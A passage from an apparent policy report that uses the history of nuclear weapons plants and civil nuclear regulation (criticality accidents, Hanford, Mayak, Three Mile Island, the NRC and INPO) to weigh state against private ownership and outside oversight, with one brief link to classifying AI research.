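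The Act also introduced restricted data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", and anything about producing bomb material or using it for power, unless the Commission decided that publication would do no harm. People came to call such information "born secret", because a physicist working alone could create it by having an idea. Anyone who passed it on to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The ban on sharing it applied to allies too, so Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb, lost access to American work.

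Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the rules on restricted nuclear data as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. They point out that there are no widely publicised reports of a non-state actor having a nuclear weapon, and suggest that the secrecy rules may have helped indirectly. The difficulty of making fissile material is probably a bigger reason. They also expect American courts to presume that a ban on publishing research is unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

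The clauses that mattered most for safety, which attracted less attention, made the Commission responsible for both producing bomb material and regulating the safety of that work. The President had to decide at least once a year how much the Commission would produce. The Commission also had to write the safety rules and send its own employees to inspect the contractors. A joint committee of Congress oversaw the Commission, but no outside regulator could inspect a weapons plant or shut one down.

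### Accidental chain reactions

A criticality accident is an unintended nuclear chain reaction. It needs enough uranium-235 or plutonium in a compact shape. In a long, thin pipe, most neutrons escape through the sides before they can split another atom, so a solution that is safe in narrow pipes may start a chain reaction in a wide tank. The burst of radiation can kill people standing next to it, but the reaction does not explode like a bomb because heat and bubbles soon spread the material out.

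The first two deaths were at Los Alamos, and the same 6.2-kilogram ball of plutonium caused both. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around it to reflect neutrons back inwards when he dropped one on top. He died 25 days later. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over the ball, holding the gap open with only a screwdriver, which slipped. He died nine days later. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* (1971) attributes both accidents to stacking the reflector by hand. The laboratory stopped doing such experiments by hand only after the second death, and then moved the operators a quarter of a mile away.

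*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes 60 such accidents. Thirty-eight happened in research reactors or in experiments like Slotin's, where people meant to come close to a chain reaction. The other 22 happened in process plants, where workers dissolve, purify and shape the material and a chain reaction should never occur. The table groups these 22 by site, and "government" includes contractor-operated plants.

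| Country | Site | Owner | Dates | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Mayak | Government | March 1953, April 1957, January 1958, December 1960, September 1962, December 1965, December 1968 | 5 |
| Soviet Union | Siberian Chemical Combine | Government | July 1961, January 1963, December 1963, December 1978 | 0 |
| Soviet Union | Electrostal | Government | November 1965 | 0 |
| Russia | Novosibirsk | Government-controlled company | May 1997 | 0 |
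| United States | Y-12, Oak Ridge | Government | June 1958 | 0 |
| United States | Los Alamos | Government | December 1958 | 1 |
| United States | Idaho Chemical Processing Plant | Government | October 1959, January 1961, October 1978 | 0 |
| United States | Hanford | Government | April 1962 | 0 |
| United States | United Nuclear, Wood River Junction | Commercial | July 1964 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | Windscale | Government | August 1970 | 0 |
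| Japan | JCO, Tokaimura | Commercial | September 1999 | 2 |

Government sites had 20 of the 22 accidents and six of the nine deaths, but these are counts and not rates. A rate needs the number of plant-years, which means adding up the years that each plant operated:

accident rate = accidents ÷ plant-years

McLaughlin and colleagues give no such figure. If government plants had operated for ten times as many plant-years as commercial ones, the two accident rates would be equal. Governments did nearly all the work with weapons material during the Cold War, so the real ratio could be higher, which would mean commercial plants had the worse record. There were only two commercial accidents, so one more or one fewer would change the comparison substantially.

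The list was also incomplete for decades. The 1989 edition of the review had eight process accidents, seven American and one British. It had none of the twelve Soviet accidents, because Russian specialists began sharing their records with Los Alamos only in the 1990s. Even now the Russian cases depend on plant notes and interviews, and the Russian co-authors work at the institute that oversees the plants.

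The change in the accident rate over time is better evidence about state ownership than the totals are. No process accidents were reported in the first years after the war, when the quantities were small. From the late 1950s to the mid-1960s, each of the two countries had about one a year, as production grew much faster than attention to safety. The rate then fell by a factor of about ten. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the decline to safer vessels, staff who worked only on preventing these accidents, and written standards. Mayak and the other Soviet plants had used wide vessels almost everywhere to maximize production, and by 1968 they had replaced more than 95% of them. Governments owned the plants throughout, so state ownership was compatible with both the years of frequent accidents and the later improvement.

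### How the plants came to have accidents

Equipment failure alone caused none of the 22 accidents. At Mayak in March 1953, the written rules set a limit of 500 grams of plutonium for each vessel and required three of the seven vessels in one row to stay empty. Two of those three were in use, and several vessels were over the limit. Two operators, who had not been trained to recognise a chain reaction, moved solution into a vessel in the corridor and saw it foam and grow hot. They pumped it back out, told nobody and finished their shift, but one of them fell ill two days later and lost both legs.

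Four years later, a worker at the same site died after managers had replaced the regular scraping of vessels with a quick acid rinse, partly to save time. Uranium had built up inside the vessels as a hard crust.

Fear of his superiors had much to do with a Mayak shift supervisor's death in December 1968. A tank held too much plutonium, and he tried to fix this with an improvised arrangement of hoses and a glass bottle before management found out. Everyone evacuated after the first burst of radiation. The supervisor then tricked the radiation officer into leaving, went back in alone and apparently tried to empty the vessel, which set off a larger burst. McLaughlin and colleagues concluded that employers should encourage staff to report their own mistakes and should punish mistakes less. Workers have the same reason to hide a breach of a safety limit whether a state employer treats it as an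 offence or a company threatens to sack them.

The Los Alamos accident of December 1958 is the clearest test of self-inspection, because the laboratory's own criticality safety committee had reviewed the plutonium area about a month earlier. The laboratory already planned to replace the large tanks with narrow pipes, which would take six to eight months. The committee accepted the old tanks until then because the working rules had prevented accidents for more than seven years. Then an operator switched on a stirrer in a tank where plutonium had collected in a floating layer. The stirring thickened the middle of the layer enough to start a chain reaction, and he died of radiation exposure 36 hours later. After the accident, the laboratory installed the new equipment in about six weeks. The committee had understood the hazard, but the timetable it accepted turned out to be far longer than necessary.

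Criticality accidents mostly harmed the people in the room. Only the one at Tokaimura gave members of the public a measurable dose, so the harm that weapons plants did to their neighbours came from what they released into the air and water.

### Hanford and the people downwind

Hanford extracted plutonium by dissolving uranium from its reactors in acid, which released radioactive iodine through the chimneys. Between 1944 and 1947 the site released nearly 685,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of it, according to the *ACHRE Report* by President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. The Atomic Energy Commission took over in 1947 and reviewed safety at its plants. Its advisers told it that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". By 1949 Hanford had cut its daily iodine releases to a thousandth of their wartime peak, mainly by letting the fuel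 cool for longer and installing gas scrubbers. This is the best evidence in the American record that a government owner can clean up its own plants without an outside regulator.

In December of the same year, Hanford suspended those precautions. The Soviet Union had just tested its first bomb, and the Air Force wanted to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants from the gases they gave off. Its instruments could barely detect Hanford because the plant's emissions had become so low. The Air Force, the Commission and General Electric therefore agreed to turn off the scrubbers and process some "green" fuel, which had cooled for only 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100.

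The half-life of iodine-131 is eight days, so the amount left in the fuel after *t* days is

starting amount × (1/2)^(*t*/8)

After 16 days a quarter of the iodine remains, and after 96 days about one part in 4,000, so the short cooling time left roughly a thousand times as much iodine in the fuel. The scrubbers would normally have caught about 90% of what came out.

The Green Run released about 8,000 curies of iodine on the night of 2–3 December. The plan called for weather that would keep the gas aloft and dilute it. Those conditions did not occur, but Jack Healy of Hanford's radiation safety staff decided to go ahead, and he later recalled no pressure from the Air Force. The cloud hung over the area for days. Readings on vegetation reached 400 times the level that experts then considered safe for livestock over the long term. Herbert Parker, the site's manager, called the risk to personnel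 negligible, but wrote that his safety staff would resist doing it again.

The Advisory Committee found that the effects on public health were quite limited, and the Green Run released only about 1% as much as Hanford had in its worst years. But nobody involved knew that iodine reaches people mainly through milk from cows on contaminated pasture, so they could not have planned for the largest danger, which was to children. It is also doubtful that the experiment was useful, since the Air Force's classified histories of atomic intelligence do not mention it, and a 1952 Commission manual on detecting plutonium plants relied on Hanford's routine surveys instead.

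The public first learned of the Green Run in 1986, when activists obtained 19,000 pages of Hanford documents. *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a fact sheet by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists twelve other radioactive releases at three sites between 1948 and 1952. Radiation from two of the Los Alamos tests reached small towns 70 miles away.

### The radiation experiments

The Commission and other agencies also paid for experiments on people. The House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power's *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs* (1986) described 31 of them, involving about 695 people, many of whom stood to gain little or no medical benefit. The reports drew little attention until the 1990s, when President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee. Its *Final Report* counted several thousand government-sponsored experiments between 1944 and 1974. Many were ordinary studies with tiny doses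 of radioactive tracers. In the most notorious experiment, doctors working with the Manhattan Project injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium between 1945 and 1947 to see how quickly the body got rid of it. They told the patients little or nothing about what the substance was.

The plutonium study was meant to help protect the project's own workers by setting exposure limits. The secrecy that followed is harder to excuse. In 1947 a Commission memorandum directed that documents on human experiments stay secret if they might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits, reasons that had nothing to do with the Soviet Union. The Commission's general manager also set conditions for consent that year, but they did little good because few of the researchers seem to have heard of them.

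Universities and hospitals carried out much of this research, but the government provided the money and radioactive material and had the power to classify the results.

### Castle Bravo and Windscale

Government physicists badly underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. They expected about five or six megatons and got fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that the more common of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Fallout fell on inhabited islands in the Marshall group, and the Americans took about two days to evacuate the people of Rongelap, the worst affected. The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency responsible for the bomb, published the official study of the exposed Marshallese and American servicemen, *Some Effects of Ionizing Radiation on Human Beings*, edited by Cronkite,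 Bond and Dunham (1956).

Fallout also covered a Japanese fishing boat, whose 23 crew members fell ill. One died that September. Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, told reporters that the boat must have been well inside the danger zone, but it had been outside. Hanford had kept the Green Run secret, but the Commission could not do the same with this accident because the crew sailed home to Japan with radioactive ash on their deck.

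No private firm was likely to test a hydrogen bomb, so Castle Bravo says little about who should own a laboratory.

At Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, the British government ran two reactors that made plutonium for bombs. Engineers designed them largely without American help because of US restricted data rules. Both reactors used graphite, which slowly stores energy as neutrons knock its atoms out of place, so operators had to heat it from time to time to release the energy safely. In October 1957 they did this with too few thermometers in the right places, and fuel in one reactor caught fire, burning for about three days.

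Before the fire at Windscale, the staff had been under heavy pressure because the British government wanted a hydrogen bomb before a treaty could ban tests. The reactors were making tritium, which they had not been designed to do, and engineers had trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel to increase output. Filters on the chimneys caught much of the radioactive dust from the fire. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on adding them after construction of the chimneys had begun, and colleagues called them Cockcroft's Follies. Officials also knew by then that fallout could contaminate milk, and they poured away the supply from some 200 square miles. Later estimates attribute up to about 240 cancers to the fire.

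William Penney, who had led the work on the British bomb, chaired the inquiry. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld his full report because he feared it would spoil the chance of renewed nuclear cooperation with the United States, and released a milder account. The full text came out thirty years later. Parliament created a licensing system for nuclear sites in 1959 but exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, the public body that had run Windscale.

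### Mayak and Sverdlovsk

Mayak, in the southern Urals, was the Soviet counterpart of Hanford, built in great haste. Between 1949 and 1956 it discharged about 2.75 million curies of liquid radioactive waste directly into the Techa, a small river that villagers used for drinking, watering animals and irrigating gardens. About 28,000 people lived along its banks. The authorities eventually moved about 7,500 of them, but for years did not tell them why.

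On 29 September 1957 the cooling failed on a buried tank of waste from the Mayak plant. The waste dried out, heated up and exploded with the force of many tons of TNT. Most of the radioactivity fell near the tank, but about two million curies drifted over thousands of square miles. The first evacuations began a week or more later, and about 10,000 people eventually lost their homes. Hanford had also released a large amount of radioactivity, but the two sites' totals are not directly comparable, because most of Hanford's iodine decayed within weeks, while the strontium from Mayak has a half-life of about 29 years.

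The Soviet government did not admit the 1957 explosion at its Mayak plutonium plant until 1989. The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev had mentioned it in print in 1976, but some Western experts did not believe him. The Central Intelligence Agency had had reports of an accident since around 1960 but did not publish them. The Soviet government was hiding a failure, and the American government had its own weapons plants and a young nuclear power industry to protect.

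The 1979 anthrax leak from the military plant at Sverdlovsk shows that the problem was not limited to nuclear technology. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty banning biological weapons, so it could not acknowledge the plant's real work, and no civilian inspector could have checked it. Officials blamed the outbreak on bad meat, which misdirected the public health response. They seized meat and warned people about food, while doctors had to treat patients without knowing where the infection had come from. In 1988 Soviet officials presented the same explanation in the United States, where some distinguished scientists found it plausible. The truth emerged partly because two local pathologists had hidden their notes and tissue samples. In the early 1990s a team under the American biologist Matthew Meselson found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on one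 particular day.

### Quotas, secrecy and self-inspection

None of these plants had shareholders, so the profit motive does not explain their safety record. But they all had production targets, which can push managers towards the same shortcuts. McLaughlin and colleagues note that most of the process accidents happened in the peak years of the Cold War, when high output seemed to matter more than anything else. The race between the two governments put pressure on the plants, much as competition for customers might have in a market, and a manager at Mayak had more to fear from missing a target than most company managers do.

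Secrecy made the plants less safe. During the war DuPont wanted to hold a practice evacuation at Hanford, but Groves refused because it would have broken security. In 1946 a Hanford biologist had to pose as a Department of Agriculture official to measure iodine in farmers' animals, accompanied by two security agents who handled most of the deception. When contamination in the Columbia River rose in the 1950s, Parker warned that parts of it might have to be closed to fishing. Hanford published no figures on the fish for many years, partly because an enemy could have used them to estimate plutonium production and partly to avoid bad publicity. Outsiders cannot tell which of these motives leads officials to withhold information, and the officials do not have to decide between them.

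The courts gave little help to people who thought they had been harmed. In 1984 a federal judge found the government negligent for failing to warn people downwind of its bomb tests in Nevada. An appeals court reversed this in 1987 because the law protects the government from claims over policy decisions. Congress set up a compensation scheme in 1990. By contrast, Cutter Laboratories, a private company, faced lawsuits within months of its bad polio vaccine.

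All this might have mattered less if the plants had had an independent inspector. The Commission had some concern for safety, as the fall in Hanford's iodine releases shows, and its health physicists were often ahead of their time. But they worked for the organisation that needed the plutonium. Parker could say that his staff would resist another Green Run, but he had no regulator to turn to if the Commission overruled them.

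### Commercial accidents and outside inspectors

The two fatal accidents at commercial plants are reasons not to expect too much from private ownership or a separate regulator. At Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, in 1964, a worker at United Nuclear mistook a bottle of concentrated uranium solution for a very weak one and poured it into a wide mixing tank. He died 49 hours later. The company had been using the tank for cleaning work that its licence did not cover. The plant had been running for 131 days, and its regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, had not yet visited.

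At Tokaimura in 1999, three workers for the Japanese company JCO were preparing fuel for an experimental reactor. The licence required them to dissolve small batches of uranium and store the solution in narrow columns. The company had already replaced the dissolving vessel with steel buckets, which saved about an hour, and the workers poured the solution into a wide tank because it was easier to empty. A chain reaction began near the end of the seventh batch and continued for almost twenty hours. Two of the three men died. McLaughlin and colleagues list company pressure for efficiency among the causes but also blame the regulator. The licence stated that a criticality accident was not credible, so the plant had no proper alarm for one and no plan to stop it.

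Outside oversight of the American weapons plants came late. When Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, it gave the new civil nuclear regulator no authority over the plants. In 1984 a federal court ruled that hazardous waste law applied to the Y-12 plant. In 1988, after Chernobyl and a series of revelations about Hanford and other sites, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. This independent body inspects the plants and publishes recommendations, and the Secretary of Energy must reply to them. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a government plant in Colorado that made plutonium parts for bombs. Its contractor, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million.

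The effect of this oversight is hard to measure. The last process criticality accident at an American government site in the review was in 1978, ten years before the Board existed, and the end of the Cold War removed most of the production pressure soon after the Board began work. The stronger case for outside oversight is that outsiders exposed waste and contamination that the owners had kept secret for decades. Their ability to do this depends on how much the government lets them see. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments noted that by the 1990s environmental law generally required agencies to review planned releases and tell the public about them, but that secrecy could undermine both steps. The Committee was not sure that this law would have prevented another Green Run.

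## Civil nuclear power: private operators, a regulator and the effect of competition

Congress ended the state monopoly on nuclear reactors in 1954, eight years after creating it, mainly because of foreign competition. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, by Walker and Wellock (2010), two historians at the American nuclear regulator, describes officials who saw no urgent need for nuclear power at home but feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first. Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned in 1953 that countries short of power would drift towards Moscow if it won the "nuclear power race". Rivalry with the Soviet Union, which had been a reason to keep the technology in government hands, became a reason to open it to private companies.

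The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors under licence from the Commission. A company needed a construction permit, which required an acceptable safety analysis, and then an operating licence, which required a finished plant that met all the rules. It could therefore start building before anyone had settled the harder safety questions. The Commission kept its weapons work and also became responsible for encouraging a private nuclear industry and protecting the public from its hazards.

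The industry needed a lot of encouragement because nuclear electricity was sure to cost more than electricity from coal for years. The Commission offered research in its own laboratories, subsidies and seven years' free use of government fuel. Many Democrats in Congress wanted the government to build the reactors itself, and a 1956 bill for six public pilot plants narrowly failed. The Commission was under pressure to show that private firms were making progress. One commissioner, Willard Libby, said in 1955 that the great hazard was "unnecessary regulation".

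### A reactor near Detroit

The two jobs soon conflicted. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced reactor that makes new fuel as it runs, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, told the Commission that the panel had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public.

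In June, Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking in August, although his staff had not finished reviewing the application. The next day Murray revealed the panel's doubts. The Commission refused to give the panel's report to the governor of Michigan, and in August it granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that the Commission would not ordinarily do this, but said that waiting could delay an important programme.

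A fault in the flow of the reactor's sodium coolant eventually melted two of its 103 fuel assemblies, but no radiation escaped, according to Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*. They point out that the safety barriers were never seriously tested and that a popular book about the near-loss of Detroit exaggerated. The Commission's conduct was probably the worse failure. It had tried to keep its safety advisers' doubts from the people living nearby and had then overridden those doubts.

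### The liability cap

Companies also worried about what an accident might cost them. Private insurers would cover up to $60 million per reactor, far more than they offered any other industry, but a bad accident could cost much more. General Electric told Congress that without further protection it would stop work on a power station it was building in Illinois. The Price-Anderson Act of August 1957 added $500 million of government cover for each accident and limited the industry's liability to the combined total of private and government cover. Senator Clinton Anderson wanted to limit the government's commitment and chose the figure rather arbitrarily. He also used the bill to establish the Advisory Committee in law, make its licensing reports public and require public hearings. The Commission disliked these reforms but accepted them to get the insurance.

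The cap guaranteed victims some compensation, but it also meant that reactor owners would not bear the full cost of the worst accidents. In simplified form, the industry's expected bill for damage to the public is

chance of an accident × the smaller of (damage, cap)

Congress later replaced most of the government's share with payments from the industry. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, each operator in the early 2000s carried $200 million of insurance, and all operators shared any damage above that equally, up to about $88 million per reactor. The total came to about $9.5 billion, while credible estimates of the damage from a very bad accident ran to hundreds of billions. The industry would pay less than 5% of the damage from a $200 billion accident.

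This is less generous than the wartime contract at Hanford, where the government took on all of DuPont's liabilities. A nuclear company could also lose its reactor, which may be worth billions. Because the operators share the cost, each has a financial reason to care how well the others run their plants.

### Splitting the Commission

Utilities ordered so many reactors in the 1960s that the Commission's licensing and inspection work grew sixfold, while the staff who did it grew by only 50 percent. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. The industry complained about the delays, and a growing number of critics complained about safety.

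The Commission handled the critics badly. Experiments had raised doubts about emergency core cooling, the system that floods a reactor with water if its normal coolant escapes. In June 1971 the Commission rushed out interim rules before its task force had finished studying it, partly to avoid delaying licences. It then held 135 days of hearings, where its own experts disagreed in public. In July 1971 a federal court ruled that the Commission's reading of a new environmental law made "a mockery of the Act".

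Walker and Wellock think the Commission regulated more conscientiously than its reputation suggests. In 1971, for instance, it proposed cutting the radiation that plants could release by a factor of about 100, despite protests from the industry. But the Commission was also promoting nuclear power, so many critics doubted that it would enforce the new limits.

Supporters and opponents of nuclear power both backed splitting the Atomic Energy Commission. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon wanted an agency that could license plants faster, while opponents wanted a tougher regulator. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974. It gave research, promotion and the weapons plants to a new energy agency, and civil licensing and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. Four of the NRC's first five commissioners had worked with the old Commission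 (Geiger 2026, *The transformation of the NRC*).

### Three Mile Island

The first serious accident under the new regulator happened within months, at a plant that the federal government owned. In March 1975, a technician checking for air leaks with a lighted candle at the Tennessee Valley Authority's Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to some cable insulation. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment.

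The accident at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania plant run by the private utility Metropolitan Edison, was much worse. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open and cooling water poured out of one of the reactors. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the instruments did not clearly show the leak, and the operators misread the situation and cut the flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and fewer than 20 curies of the reactor's 66 million curies of iodine-131 escaped. About 144,000 people left the area over five days. Studies over the next two decades found no rise in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident.

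A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny thought the operators had turned a minor incident into a serious accident. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the commission also blamed their training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents, and held the utility, its suppliers and the NRC responsible. Other plants had already had similar malfunctions, but nobody had collected the reports and passed them on.

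Metropolitan Edison's training had met the NRC's standards, but the commission called those standards "shallow", according to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*. The NRC proposed to fine the company $155,000, the legal maximum, which was tiny compared with the loss of the reactor and a clean-up that cost around a billion dollars.

The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that, even after the agency was split, some of the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced how the NRC regulated. The commission added that after years in which no member of the public had been harmed, the belief that plants were safe enough had become a conviction. GAO, Congress's auditor, also reviewed the NRC's early years in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980), subtitled "More Aggressive Leadership Needed".

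The NRC became more aggressive. It stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, tightened operator training and testing, and set up an office to study malfunctions across the industry. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978.

### How the industry came to inspect itself

The Kemeny Commission also warned that a company could meet every government requirement and still be unsafe, so the industry would have to set and enforce its own higher standards. The utilities had already begun to organise, and in 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams of experienced nuclear staff, some on loan from other utilities, to evaluate each plant every couple of years. INPO also circulates reports of malfunctions. Such reports might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island.

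INPO has no legal power to fine a company or close a plant. Its grades are confidential, but its president would go through them in front of the industry's assembled chief executives. Executives whose plants had the lowest grades had to face colleagues who believed that another meltdown anywhere could ruin all their companies. The utilities' mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, also required its members to belong to INPO and considered the grades when it set premiums.

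Even so, a stubborn company could ignore INPO for years. INPO repeatedly criticised the management of Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's directors a damning assessment, and its top executives left in 1988. Peer pressure worked much better once the regulator had shown that it would close a plant.

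Reactors became more reliable after 1979. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident*, used a statistical model of how long plants ran between unplanned outages and found that the risk of an outage had fallen. This matters for safety because most unplanned outages start with an emergency shutdown, which puts great stress on the equipment. But INPO's creation, tougher regulation by the NRC and the shock of the accident all came at about the same time, so it is not possible to tell from this improvement how much INPO contributed.

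Critics say the NRC has given too much of its authority to INPO, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The two work closely, and jointly prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (NRC, 2026) for the Convention on Nuclear Safety. INPO keeps its grades confidential, which probably makes plant staff more candid with its inspectors but means the public cannot use the grades to identify badly run plants.

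### Chernobyl

The Soviet state designed, owned, ran and inspected the reactors at Chernobyl, in Ukraine. On 26 April 1986 the operators of the fourth reactor switched off safety systems for a test and lost control of the chain reaction. The reactor exploded, and it had no containment building to hold in the radioactivity. About thirty workers and firefighters died within a few months, and fallout spread across much of Europe. Walker and Wellock record that iodine-131 levels around Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, were three times as high after Chernobyl as after the plant's own accident.

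They also describe the operators' blunders as beyond belief, which was a common view in 1986. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers put much more of the blame on the design. When the control rods first entered the core, they could briefly increase the power instead of reducing it. Soviet designers had known about this since at least 1983 but had not fixed the rods or properly warned the operators. By 1986 the Soviet Union had a separate nuclear safety inspectorate, but it was three years old and too weak to overrule the ministries that built and ran the plants. Independent engineers could not publish their doubts, and residents could not sue.

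Ownership alone does not explain which nuclear operators have been safe. France has run dozens of reactors for decades through a mostly state-owned company without an accident like Chernobyl. The worst accident since Chernobyl, at Fukushima in 2011, happened at a private Japanese company's plant after an earthquake and tsunami. The company's regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry found that the regulator had been far too close to the industry. At both Fukushima and state-owned Chernobyl, inspectors could not or would not stand up to the people who wanted the reactors running.

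### What happened when reactors changed hands

The United States later provided a better test of ownership, because many reactors got new owners with different incentives while the federal safety regulator stayed the same. Most private utilities had been local monopolies, and state officials set their prices to cover their costs. From the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers, whose revenue depended on market prices.

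In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, Davis and Wolfram (2012) linked deregulation and the accompanying consolidation to a 10% increase in operating performance, mostly from shorter outages. Their data covered individual reactors over 40 years, according to an NBER summary of their work, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (2011). In an earlier version of the paper, Davis and Wolfram (2011) valued the extra electricity at about $2.5 billion a year and estimated that it avoided almost 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide annually.

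Shorter outages could mean better management or skimped maintenance. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, checked which by comparing safety records before and after the sales:

effect of a sale = change at sold reactors − change at unsold reactors

This difference-in-differences estimate removes the effect of anything that affected all reactors equally, such as the inspection system that the NRC introduced in 2000. Safety improved at the sold reactors relative to the others. In an article for the LSE (2014), Hausman reports fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions, less radiation exposure for workers and fewer "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that signal a malfunction. The estimates are imprecise because these events are uncommon, but they held up when Hausman varied the analysis.

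A likely reason is that a malfunction often stops the reactor. A regulated utility could pass much of the cost of an outage on to its customers, while an independent producer lost the income itself, so preventing malfunctions became more profitable. But competition was not the only change, because by the end of this period the three largest companies controlled about a third of American nuclear capacity, and many reactors had more experienced managers as a result. The method is also valid only if sold and unsold reactors would otherwise have changed in the same way. If the sold reactors had more room for improvement at the start, some of their gains might have come anyway.

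Neither study can say much about meltdowns. Suppose that the chance of one is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and that a sale doubles it. Fifty sold reactors running for ten years give 500 reactor-years, so the expected number of meltdowns is

500 × 1/10,000 = 0.05 without the sales

500 × 2/10,000 = 0.10 with them

The most likely number of catastrophes is zero in both cases, so researchers have to rely on smaller events and hope that these rise and fall with the risk of a catastrophe. They often do, as at Three Mile Island, where the accident began with a stuck valve. But the incentive that probably produced Hausman's result is weaker for catastrophes, because the owner pays for an ordinary outage, while the liability cap leaves most of the cost of a very large accident to other people. A company could rationally spend a lot on avoiding small malfunctions and too little on protection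 against a once-in-a-thousand-years flood. Only a regulator or a much higher cap would give it a reason to do more.

### Public and private rule-breaking

The sales moved reactors from one kind of private owner to another, so they provide little evidence about government ownership. The best large comparison of public and private ownership comes from environmental law. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private facilities of the same type, adjusting for differences such as size, local poverty and state. It covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

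| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking clean air rules in a given year | 9% more likely |
| Being a high-priority violator of clean air rules | 20% more likely |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more |
| Failures to test water or report results properly | 29% more |
| Fine after breaking clean air rules | 20% less likely |
| Any punishment after breaking clean air rules | 1% less likely, not statistically significant |
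| Formal action against a water utility after a violation | 3% less likely, not statistically significant |

Konisky and Teodoro offer a political explanation. A private firm can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while a public manager has to ask politicians for the money. Regulators also have less power over a public body. They can rarely close one (the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down the US Navy), taxpayers pay any fines, and the body may have allies in the legislature.

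The gaps in air pollution violations are small in absolute terms, at about one percentage point each. When the clean air comparison included all kinds of facility, public ones still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, and only 15 of the 346 public power plants were federal, so the results come mainly from town utilities, which have little in common with a national weapons laboratory. The study also counts breaches of rules, most of them minor, so it cannot show whether public owners are more likely to have a disaster.

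An older review by Davies and Probst, in *Regulating Government*, found that public bodies made up two-thirds of the major facilities in serious breach of the Clean Water Act. This figure is less useful because governments own most sewage works. They also called the Energy Department's nuclear sites the country's worst hazardous waste problem, but thought the data too poor for a full comparison of the public and private sectors.

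These results suggest that an outside regulator finds it somewhat harder to control a public body than a company, but they do not show that governments should sell their plants. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky said that privatisation could be one solution but was not the only one, and that public bodies might do better with stronger incentives and more help.

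### Regulation since 2025

American policy has recently moved back towards promoting nuclear power. Congress took the job of promotion away from the regulator in 1974, then gave a little of it back in 2024 with a law telling the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) not to limit the use of nuclear energy unnecessarily. President Trump went further in May 2025, when he signed *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). He criticised the NRC for guarding against remote risks instead of "efficiently promoting safe, abundant nuclear energy", and ordered it to cut staff, rewrite its regulations, reconsider its radiation limits and decide every application for a new reactor within 18 months.

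The next month Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners. Geiger writes that no president had dismissed a sitting commissioner before, and that the Supreme Court has since affirmed the president's power to remove the heads of independent agencies. More than 500 of the NRC's roughly 2,800 staff left during 2025, including many of its most senior technical experts. Three of the five current commissioners have worked in the nuclear industry, compared with about a fifth of all commissioners since 1975. The new chairman, Ho Nieh, has promised the NRC "will not be an impediment to nuclear deployment", though he says that enabling nuclear power does not mean compromising on safety.

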